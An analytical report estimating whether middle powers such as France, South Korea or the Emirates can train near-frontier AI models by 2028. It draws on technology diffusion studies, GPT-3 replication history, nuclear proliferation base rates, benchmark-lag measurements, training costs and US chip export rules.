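*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied how long 15 technologies, including steamships, electricity and the internet, took to reach 166 countries. On average, a technology reached a country 45 years after it was invented.

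Comin and Hobijn infer the date of adoption from the shape of a country's usage curve. Use grows steeply soon after a technology arrives and then levels off, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started late. For steam and motor ships, an earlier version of their paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The method needs decent data, and 836 of 1,278 pairs of country and technology gave plausible and precise estimates.

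Lags vary widely around the average, and they depend more on the technology than on the country. In the 2008 version, differences between technologies directly explain 54 percent of the variation and differences between countries 18 percent. Railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extend the data to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper. They put the average lag at seven years for third-generation mobile networks and two for the fourth generation. The trend cannot continue for long, because at 4.3 years per decade the average lag would soon fall below zero.

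Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, find that the ranking of countries in technology adoption is very similar from one technology to the next. South Korea, a candidate for near-frontier AI, is an exception, as are Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong. These four often had longer lags than sub-Saharan Africa for technologies invented before 1950, but were about as fast as the rich countries of the OECD for later ones.

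A technology can arrive in a country without many people using it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates when technologies arrived in each country and how intensively they were used there, with data covering 25 technologies and 139 countries. Over two centuries the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries narrowed, while the gap in intensity of use widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. By the paper's calculation, these patterns account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups since 1820.

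Mobile networks may be an exception to this pattern. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use fourth-generation networks 35 percent more intensively than advanced ones, but the underlying data count people who live within range of a signal, which is weak evidence of how they use it.

All of these figures measure use. A country counts as having adopted aviation when its people fly, even if it imports every aircraft. The long averages and the recent short ones are both precedents for renting or running AI, but they have little bearing on who can train it. Production has been much more concentrated than use. After seventy years of jet travel, Boeing and Airbus still build nearly all of the world's large airliners.

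### Who caught up with GPT-3

The closest precedent for training a frontier model is training an earlier one. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, then the most capable language model, in May 2020 but did not release the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, traces which developers had caught up by late 2022. Google's DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months. Cottier counted a model as a replication only if it had the same architecture, was trained from scratch, and scored within two percent of the original on the same benchmarks.

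Developers outside the United States and China reached roughly the same capability sooner by building their own variants of GPT-3. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced a model with 204 billion parameters in May 2021. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that had raised about $34.5 million, announced one with 178 billion that August. Cottier was only 50 percent confident that Naver's model was as good as GPT-3. If these models did match it, both companies met the twelve-month standard for a near-frontier model, because GPT-3 was still the leading model a year before each announcement.

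Computing power was the biggest obstacle for followers, and expertise was the second biggest. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that all the computing for the project, including experiments and failures, cost $49 million. For OPT-175B, two years later, the estimates are $1.7 million and $6 million. Better chips explain much of the saving. OPT-175B's core team had 11 people, while OpenAI's had 25.

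A larger budget could also make up for inexperience. Rethink Priorities estimated that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with a computing budget of about $2 million, but that four people with two years' relevant experience between them could have done it with about $10 million. Even so, Cottier was 85 percent confident that no university group, very small company or in-house state laboratory had publicly produced such a model on its own.

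DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers, but they lacked the insight that making language models bigger would improve them so predictably. Every serious developer now knows this, so it is no longer an obstacle. Cost has become a larger one, rising from $49 million for GPT-3 to hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. GPT-3 also stayed near the top long enough to give followers a fixed target, whereas leading companies now replace their best models within months.

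### A yearly rate, and how far it moves

To turn the nuclear record into a base rate, take the United States and the Soviet Union as the counterparts of today's leading two and look at everyone else from 1950 to the end of 2025. Eight more states built a bomb. Suppose that in an average year 25 states had the industry to build one but did not have one. This is an assumption, and a contestable one, because Pakistan and North Korea would not have been on many people's lists. Over 76 years it makes 1,900 state-years, so the rate is

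8 / 1,900 ≈ 0.42 percent per capable state per year.

Now take ten states that might plausibly train a near-frontier model: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. If each has the same yearly chance *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds in the two years to the end of 2028 is

1 − (1 − *p*)^20,

because ten states over two years make twenty state-years. With the nuclear rate, the answer is 8 percent.

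Other ways of counting the historical cases are just as easy to defend. From 1950 to 1964, perhaps 12 states were capable of building nuclear weapons in any given year, and three succeeded. Another option is to count only the fifteen states that seriously tried, which are the eight that succeeded plus Argentina, Brazil, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan. On commonly used dates, they spent a combined total of roughly 190 years on their programmes, but Montgomery and Sagan's criticism of ambiguous dates applies fully to that figure. A forecaster could also use GPT-3 instead of nuclear weapons. South Korean and Israeli companies arguably matched it within two years, which gives two successes among the same ten states.

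| Comparison | Successes | State-years | Yearly rate per state | Chance of at least one success in ten states by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States able to build a bomb, 1950–2025 | 8 | 1,900 | 0.42% | 8% |
| States able to build a bomb, 1950–1964 | 3 | 180 | 1.7% | 29% |
| States with a serious bomb programme | 8 | 190 | 4.2% | 58% |
| Models like GPT-3, May 2020 to May 2022 | 2 | 20 | 10% | 88% |

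Which earlier technology we compare AI to matters far more than chance variation in the historical record. With only eight events, the true nuclear rate could easily be half or double the observed one, but the highest rate in the table is 24 times the lowest.

The rate for serious programmes is probably the most useful of the nuclear ones, because it leaves out countries such as Sweden and Japan that chose not to try. But it applies only to states that are really trying. If three of the ten are, the chance drops from 58 to 23 percent. A constant rate also overstates the chance that a new programme will finish quickly. The quickest followers, Britain and South Africa, needed about five years, so no follower in the nuclear record started from nothing and finished in two. AI projects are much shorter. Cottier estimates that Meta's replication of GPT-3 took 78 days.

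The GPT-3 rate also has weaknesses. If Naver's model fell short, only one success remains and the chance drops from 88 to 64 percent. More importantly, the rate comes from a period when a start-up with $34.5 million could compete.

The formula also treats the ten states as independent, which they aren't. An American restriction on chip exports would hurt most of them at once, and a newly published training method would help most of them. For the same average rate, the chance that none of them succeeds is therefore higher than the formula implies.

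A state seeking near-frontier AI status also faces a deadline that a state building a bomb does not, which is a reason to estimate a lower success rate than serious nuclear programmes had. The nuclear record is a better guide to whether states will reach a fixed level of AI capability, since they can do that late.

But even there it has a serious flaw, because every new warhead needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. If a developer published or a thief leaked the weights of a model with a dangerous capability, every state with enough hardware could have that capability within days. A yearly rate per state would be the wrong measure of that kind of spread.

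## How far behind other countries' models measure

Naver and AI21 Labs each announced a model of GPT-3's size within about fifteen months of GPT-3. Research groups now score most important models on common scales, which makes it easier to check whether anyone outside the United States and China is still that close. Estimates of the lag range from about three months to more than sixteen, partly because they cover different countries and partly because analysts convert scores into months in different ways.

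### Turning scores into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even when they have not taken the same tests. As the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, it does this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which measures how sharply scores on it rise with capability. A model of capability *C* should then score about

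1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on that benchmark, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks. Epoch fits all these values together so that the formula predicts the actual scores as closely as possible. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, sits at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models had improved by only about 6.

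The horizontal method measures a model's lag as the time between the date the leader first reached that model's score and the model's own release. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.0, on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score, with 153.1, on 18 November 2025. This was 153 days earlier, so Kimi K2.6 has a lag of 5.0 months.

The vertical method starts from the difference in scores on the day of release and divides it by the leader's yearly gain. The best public model on 20 April was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.55, so the lag is

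(158.55 − 151.00) / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.5 months.

The two methods would agree if the leading score rose in a straight line. Epoch's fitted trend line passed K2.6's score of 151.0 at the end of August 2025 and stood at 160.0 when K2.6 came out, which gives a lag of a little under eight months by both methods. But the leading score actually rises in jumps. Three days after K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. The vertical lag rose to 9.2 months, while the horizontal lag grew by only three days. The error can also go the other way. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, American models had improved slowly since April, so its horizontal lag was 6.7 months and its vertical lag only 3.6.

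The horizontal method is closer to what most people mean by "months behind", but its result depends heavily on which model scores just above the follower. scaling01 therefore reports a range, using the leader that scores just above the follower for one end and the leader that scores just below it for the other. For K2.6, the range is 5.0 to 6.4 months, and the leader just below it is GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025.

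The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's 90 percent interval for K2.6 runs from 149.4 to 152.6. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 had already reached it in August 2025, and the lag is 8.4 months. Epoch also re-estimates old scores as new results come in. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell two points between the May and September 2026 tables, which equals nearly two months of progress at the current pace. This section gives decimals so that readers can check the arithmetic, but a difference of a few weeks between two countries means very little.

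### China and the open-weight models

For each day from 2023 to December 2025, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long it had been since the leading American model was no better. It treated scores within one point as equal. China's lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4.

A daily average includes the time between releases, when the lag grows by a day every day, so lags measured on the day of release are shorter. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind by both methods when it came out.

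Epoch AI reported that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. This widely quoted figure is the low end of a range, and it depends on a lenient rule. Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The vertical method converts the average score difference of 8 points into a lag of almost seven months.

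These figures now largely apply to China as well, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. This was less true in mid-2024. Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 as equal to the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, as measured on 3 December 2026. Amazon is American, so a lag among open-weight models partly reflects which models companies choose to release openly.

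The same Kimi model's gap in benchmark score widened considerably within six weeks. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported on 23 October that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the firm's Intelligence Index. Unless the firm changed its scale, new American releases must account for most of the increase.

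### The middle powers

Microsoft published the best-known ranking of countries in November 2025, as part of what Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) calls its AI Frontier Index. It compares each country's best model with the frontier, which at the time was GPT-5. Waters (2026), in *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist*, gives the full list:

| Country | Months behind the frontier |
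|---|---|
| United States | 0 |
| China | 5.3 |
| South Korea | 5.9 |
| France | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 |
| Canada | 7.8 |
| Israel | 11.6 |

On these figures, South Korea was only 18 days behind China, and all five middle powers met the twelve-month standard for a near-frontier model. That would be strong evidence against the pessimists' view, but the ranking is more than a year old and Microsoft does not seem to have updated it. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), from January, and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), from May, are both about how many people use AI, and the May report has no new figures for the frontier.

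Epoch's September 2026 table allows a partial check, but France is the only middle power with recent scores in it. The lags below are based on Epoch's scores. For the vertical method, the leader's pace is taken as 14 points a year, or 6 for the 2024 model.

| Model | Released | ECI | First leader to pass that score | Horizontal lag (months) | Vertical lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 (France) | July 2024 | 127.5 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
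| Mistral Medium 3 (France) | May 2025 | 135.3 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 7.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (France) | April 2026 | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 | 16.3 | 16.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (China) | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Mistral Medium 3 was comfortably near-frontier when it came out, scoring almost eight points above the best public model of a year earlier, which had scored 127.6. Mistral Medium 3.5 did not qualify, because it scored 4.6 points below the model it had to match, OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.1. Even the top of Mistral Medium 3.5's 90 percent interval, 145.3, was below o3's score. Epoch does not have scores for every Mistral model, so a better French one could be missing from the table, but on this evidence France dropped out of the near-frontier group some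 time between mid-2025 and April 2026.

The French case also suggests caution about Microsoft's other figures. In November 2025 the best French model with an Epoch score was still Mistral Medium 3, then six months old. Leading models had by then been above its level for 14 months, twice the lag Microsoft gave for France. Microsoft may have used a newer model that Epoch has not scored, such as one Mistral released in August 2025. Or it may have measured the lag at release, which would explain why its figure of 7.0 months is close to the 7.8 in the table. If it measured at release, the ranking understates the lag of any country whose developers release models rarely, because it leaves out the time since their last release.

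The United Arab Emirates is not among Microsoft's seven countries. NE Herald's *The AI boom is real* quotes the company's explanation that Emirati models "are not yet at the technological frontier". The only Emirati models on Epoch's scale are from the Falcon series of 2023 and 2024. Falcon-180B scored 111.7 in September 2023, six months after GPT-4 scored 126.2. The vertical method divides that 14.5-point gap by 6 points a year, which gives a lag of 29 months. The horizontal method gives a minimum of about six months. The lag could be longer because Epoch's table begins in 2023, and an earlier OpenAI model may already have reached 111.7. Falcon 2, a small model with 11 billion parameters, scored slightly lower in May 2024 and was at least 14 months behind by the same method. These scores are too old to show much about the Emirates' position today.

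Epoch's table has no scores for South Korean, Canadian, Japanese or Israeli models. Epoch can only score a model that has results on enough public benchmarks, and outsiders have little reason to run many tests on a model that few people use abroad, so the missing scores are not evidence that the models are weak. They do matter for any forecast that uses the index, because a Korean model could be nine months behind the frontier in 2028 and still not settle the question if nobody had tested it widely enough. For South Korea, Canada and Israel, Microsoft's 2025 figures are still the most useful estimates of the lag in months. Japan has neither an Epoch score nor a Microsoft estimate.

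### Whether the gap is growing

A given gap in points represents a shorter lag when the leaders are improving faster. When leaders gained 6 points a year, a 7-point gap meant a lag of 14 months. At 14 points a year, the same gap means a lag of six months. Comparisons that span 2024 therefore need to be in months, because a follower's gap in points can grow even if it stays the same number of months behind.

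If the leader gains *g* points a year and a follower gains *f*, the follower's horizontal lag grows by

12 × (1 − *f* / *g*) months per year.

Mistral's scores rose from 127.5 to 142.5 in 21 months, or about 8.5 points a year. With the leader gaining 14 points a year, that pace would put Mistral almost five months further behind each year. Its lag grew by more than this, from 3.5 months to 16.3 over the same 21 months, partly because reasoning models gave the leaders a jump of about five points on top of their faster trend. These figures cover only one company, and a single strong release could reverse much of the increase.

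Chinese models have not fallen behind in the same way. On Epoch's September scores, DeepSeek-R1 was only about a month behind when it came out in January 2025, though Epoch's study of China, which used earlier scores and a slightly different rule, never found a lag below four months. The lag was 6.7 months for Kimi K2 Thinking that November, then 5.0 and 4.4 months for the two Kimi models of 2026. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models rose from about three months in its October 2025 study to four in its May 2026 study. But the 90 percent interval around the earlier estimate was 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the rise could easily be noise.

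Some analysts expect the gap to close. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a person would take to do the tasks AI systems can complete. Mozilla puts open models 4.4 months behind closed models on this measure, but finds that task length is doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months compared with 5.5. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

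There is good reason to doubt such extrapolations. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* reached the date in its title by extending the trend on Artificial Analysis's index, but on that day Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Extending the trends on different indexes also gives different results. scaling01 calculates that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, but never on Epoch's.

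### Where benchmark lags mislead

Tuning models to known tests may make the measured lag much shorter than the real one. *How far behind are open models?* analyses 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch gives the same warning about its own estimate and suspects that open-weight developers optimise more aggressively for public benchmarks. If that is right, the true Chinese lag is probably several months longer than the headline figures. Nobody has done the same comparison for middle powers, but developers on a national project under pressure to show results would be at least as tempted to tune their models to public tests.

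A developer also chooses which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. As scaling01 points out, the 35 included no tests of long documents, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and no serious mathematics.

The gap tends to be wider on hard or unusual tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months on cyber tasks. All of these are longer than the four-month average. One explanation, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, is that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up on the previous set. An average over many benchmarks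 partly hides this wider gap because it includes older tests on which every recent model does well.

The choice of benchmarks can matter more than the choice between horizontal and vertical. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Tests of AI agents and short coding problems, where K3 is strong, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. The difference was larger for Llama 2, released in July 2023. Epoch's scores put it level with the version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo released a month earlier, but SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* averages four benchmarks from the period and gives GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7 and Llama 2 only 39.9. On that measure, open models needed another year to catch up.

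Distillation raises a different problem, because a distilled model may be as capable as its score suggests, but one cannot tell from the score whether its developer could have reached that level alone. scaling01 believes some of the recent Chinese progress comes from distillation, but admits that nobody outside the companies knows how much. If progress depends on distillation, the measured lag would hold only while followers can still use the leaders' models. The same applies to a French or Korean lag if the developer relied on the outputs of American or Chinese models.

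Benchmarks also miss models that companies have not released publicly. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. By converting Anthropic's own version of the index, scaling01 estimates the model's score at 161, which no public model reached until 23 April. The private frontier was therefore about two months ahead of the public one, possibly more, because other companies do not announce when their staff start using a model.

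Counting Mythos Preview from February hardly changes the horizontal lag. It would put Kimi K3 only nine days further behind, because K3 is well below Mythos Preview's level and GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's score by early March. The difference shows up in what scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap, which is how long a follower will need to reach the leader's present level. From the trend in Chinese models, scaling01 expects one to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April, with a plausible range of roughly nine to 14 months. For anyone worried about a dangerous capability that has just appeared in a frontier model, those 11 months are a better guide than the four or five months by which K3 trailed when it came out.

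Finally, a country's lag depends on which laboratories count as its own. Epoch listed Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom in its studies of 2025 data, but under the United States alone in May 2026. Microsoft's figure of 7.7 months for the United Kingdom only makes sense if DeepMind counts as American. If DeepMind counted as British, the United Kingdom would have led the world for three weeks in November and December 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on Epoch's index. In August 2026, the United Kingdom would have been 5.3 months behind, based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a lag similar to China's.

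## The money and computing power a frontier model takes

A developer like Mistral can improve its models every year and still fall further behind, because the cost of building a frontier model, which Horowitz would call its financial intensity, also rises every year. A state that has the money still needs a supplier to sell it the chips, and the US government partly controls who may buy them.

### What a training run costs

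Woodward and Rogoyski take two growth rates from Epoch AI's cost modelling. The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016, and by a factor of 3.5 each year since 2020. Over three years, the slower rate multiplies the cost by about 14 and the faster rate by about 43. The faster rate describes the more recent period but is based on fewer models, so neither is clearly the better guide to 2028.

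Woodward and Rogoyski also cite projections that the cost of a frontier model will rise from hundreds of millions of dollars now to between $1 billion and $3 billion by late 2027. These figures come partly from a consultancy's website and deserve less trust than the historical ones, but they fit the trend. A run that cost $500 million in late 2026 would cost $1.2 billion a year later at the slower growth rate and $1.75 billion at the faster one.

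Epoch's figures are amortised, meaning they count only the share of the hardware's price that corresponds to the time a run uses it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars. If a cluster costs $4 billion, lasts four years and spends three months on the final run, the run's share is a sixteenth of the price, or $250 million. That figure is reasonable for a company that keeps the cluster busy for the other 45 months. A government that bought the cluster to train a single national model would pay the whole $4 billion. It could rent instead, if it found a provider with 100,000 chips available.

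Such a cluster draws 130 to 180 megawatts. At 150 megawatts and an assumed eight cents per kilowatt-hour, three months of electricity costs about $26 million, a tenth of the hardware charge. European industry pays roughly twice the American price for power, which would raise the electricity bill to about a fifth of the hardware charge. Cheap electricity is therefore a smaller advantage than Gulf or Nordic governments might hope. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, by the World Bank economist Lokshin (2026), models trade in computing among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price. Getting enough power is harder than paying for it, since grid connections and cooling systems take years to build. A one-gigawatt data centre also needs close to $40 billion of capital.

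### Everything except the final run

Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. Its spending has grown fourfold a year, and OpenAI's has grown threefold. Even a final training run costing $1 billion would be only about a fortieth of Anthropic's current annual spending. The rest has to cover serving customers, experiments, post-training and models that are never released.

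A country that wants one near-frontier model can avoid most of the spending on serving customers, but it still has to pay for experiments. Cottier estimates that all the computing for GPT-3 cost four times as much as the final training run, and that the ratio for Meta's replication was three and a half. If a ratio of four still holds, a project with a $500 million final run needs about $2 billion of computing, plus researchers' pay. The ratio may well be higher now that post-training and in-house coding agents use so much computing.

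### Where the chips are

The United States and China are usually said to have ninety percent of the world's AI computing power between them. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, puts their share of data-centre capacity at more than ninety percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a lower total. Its October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, is that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, compared with 10 percent under the usual figure.

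The two estimates measure different things. Song and colleagues also give a breakdown from earlier Epoch data on known computing clusters: 75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China and 10 percent for the rest of the world, mostly Europe. Lists of clusters tend to miss small sites and are particularly unreliable for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

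Customs records cover small buyers too, but they can miss a chip's move across a second border. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about a third of all the computing power in China. If the customs-based estimate missed all of those chips, China's true share would be about 15 percent and the two countries' combined share about 87 percent. Smuggling could therefore account for most of the disagreement, though the estimate probably included some of those chips.

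The American share of the world's AI computing power is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the customs data, puts it at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, but they are weaker on average, so its share of computing power is about 10 percent.

These percentages describe where chips are, but a government may have little control over the chips in its country. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A Microsoft data centre in Europe counts towards Europe's share by location and America's by ownership. A different company may be using the chips, since Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. Training is more concentrated than either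 measure suggests. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts Epoch's database of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

On the customs-based estimate, the rest of the world has received almost twice as much AI computing power as China, yet China's best models are much closer to the frontier than France's. One reason is that the rest of the world's chips are scattered. Song and colleagues count only 32 countries with AI-specific data centres, but that is still far too many for any one of them to match China. Pooling computing power, as Abecassis and colleagues propose, would help with this. Another reason is that Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. Even so, the comparison suggests that a shortage of chips only partly explains why other countries lag.

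### Buying with American permission

Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, mostly to American designs. China has an alternative in Huawei, which has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That happened partly because official Nvidia exports to China had paused. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A state that Washington refused to supply could not count on China for chips, because China does not make enough for its own developers.

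The United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so its export rules apply to Taiwanese factories. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given eighteen close allies preferential access and capped the computing power most other countries could import. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

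The same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has also required a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers all five likely routes for diversion, and the commerce secretary can add any other country to the list. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the United Arab Emirates. At least two of the ten states that could plausibly train a near-frontier model, Singapore and the Emirates, therefore need American permission for each large purchase.

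In the five newly listed countries, companies headquartered in the United States do not need the licence if the exporter reports the shipment, so Amazon can equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can. This favours renting from American firms over owning chips, even though sovereign AI projects are meant to reduce that dependence.

Another part of the rule applies worldwide and requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the limit is roughly 760 H100 chips, fewer than South Korea's A.X K1 project started with. Any government that planned to rent a new data centre to Chinese companies until its own developers needed it now has to find other customers.

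Supply can also stop before any official refuses a licence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks have reportedly suspended loans for related projects.

Even a buyer with permission has to compete for chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that chip production has become a binding constraint, and that scarcity gives Washington more leverage over where each chip goes. If so, even a rich state may have to wait behind other buyers. Woodward and Rogoyski, however, think that power, capital and data are replacing chips as the limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A country has to increase its purchases at that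 pace to keep its share of new chips. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending has grown even faster.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Any level of capability that has already been reached gets cheaper to replicate, even as the frontier gets more expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski put algorithmic progress at a halving of the required computing power every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year and a 23-fold fall over three years. This fits their estimate that a developer could replicate a 2023 model that cost tens of millions of dollars for single-digit millions in 2026. Cheaper chips make the cost fall faster. In Pilz, Heim and Brown's image-classification example, which includes both algorithmic progress and cheaper chips, the cost fell nearly fourfold a year.

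The cost of using AI has fallen much faster. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This decline directly benefits countries that run models trained by others, but it helps a country that wants to train its own only by making the finished model cheaper to use.

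The access effect and performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe come from the same arithmetic. Suppose a developer spends S dollars on training in a year when each dollar buys A units of effective computing, meaning computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. The developer gets S × A units. A rise in A carries a follower past fixed thresholds (access) but lifts the leader as well (performance), and the ratio between them is

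(S_leader × A) / (S_follower × A) = S_leader / S_follower.

The efficiency term, A, cancels out because it is the same for both sides. Better algorithms and cheaper chips therefore do not reduce the leader's advantage in effective computing, which depends only on how much each side spends. Secret methods would give the leader a higher A and increase its advantage.

### A fixed budget from 2026 to 2028

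A hypothetical country spends $250 million a year on computing for one model project. This is an eighth of the $2 billion that a frontier project needs for computing at the end of 2026, as estimated above. The cost of a new frontier project then grows by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 each year, while the cost of matching any existing model halves every eight months. The table gives the cost of matching three targets, in billions of dollars. Ranges reflect the two growth rates.

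| At the end of | The best model of that date | The best model of a year earlier | The best model of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.0 | 0.20–0.29 | 2.0 |
| 2027 | 4.8–7.0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2028 | 11.5–24.5 | 1.7–2.5 | 0.25 |

The country's budget is an eighth of the cost of today's frontier project, so that cost must halve three times before the country can afford to match today's frontier. This takes 24 months, until the end of 2028. By then, a new frontier project costs 46 to 98 times the country's budget, up from eight times at the start.

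In late 2026, near-frontier status costs $200 million to $290 million, so the country's budget is roughly enough. To keep that status at the end of 2028, it would have to match the best public model of late 2027, which would cost $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion, or seven to ten times what it spends. A country can therefore keep spending the same amount, use every new algorithm and still lose near-frontier status within a year. Something like this may have happened to Mistral, though nobody outside the company knows exactly what it spends on training.

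The result depends on how fast costs fall. If cheaper chips make them fall fourfold a year, the country reaches today's frontier in 18 months. If secrecy at the leading companies limits the decline to twofold a year, it takes three years. Near-frontier status depends more on how fast frontier spending grows. If that spending stopped rising at $2 billion, matching the year-old frontier at the end of 2028 would cost $710 million instead of about $2 billion, and the country would stay two years behind instead of falling further back.

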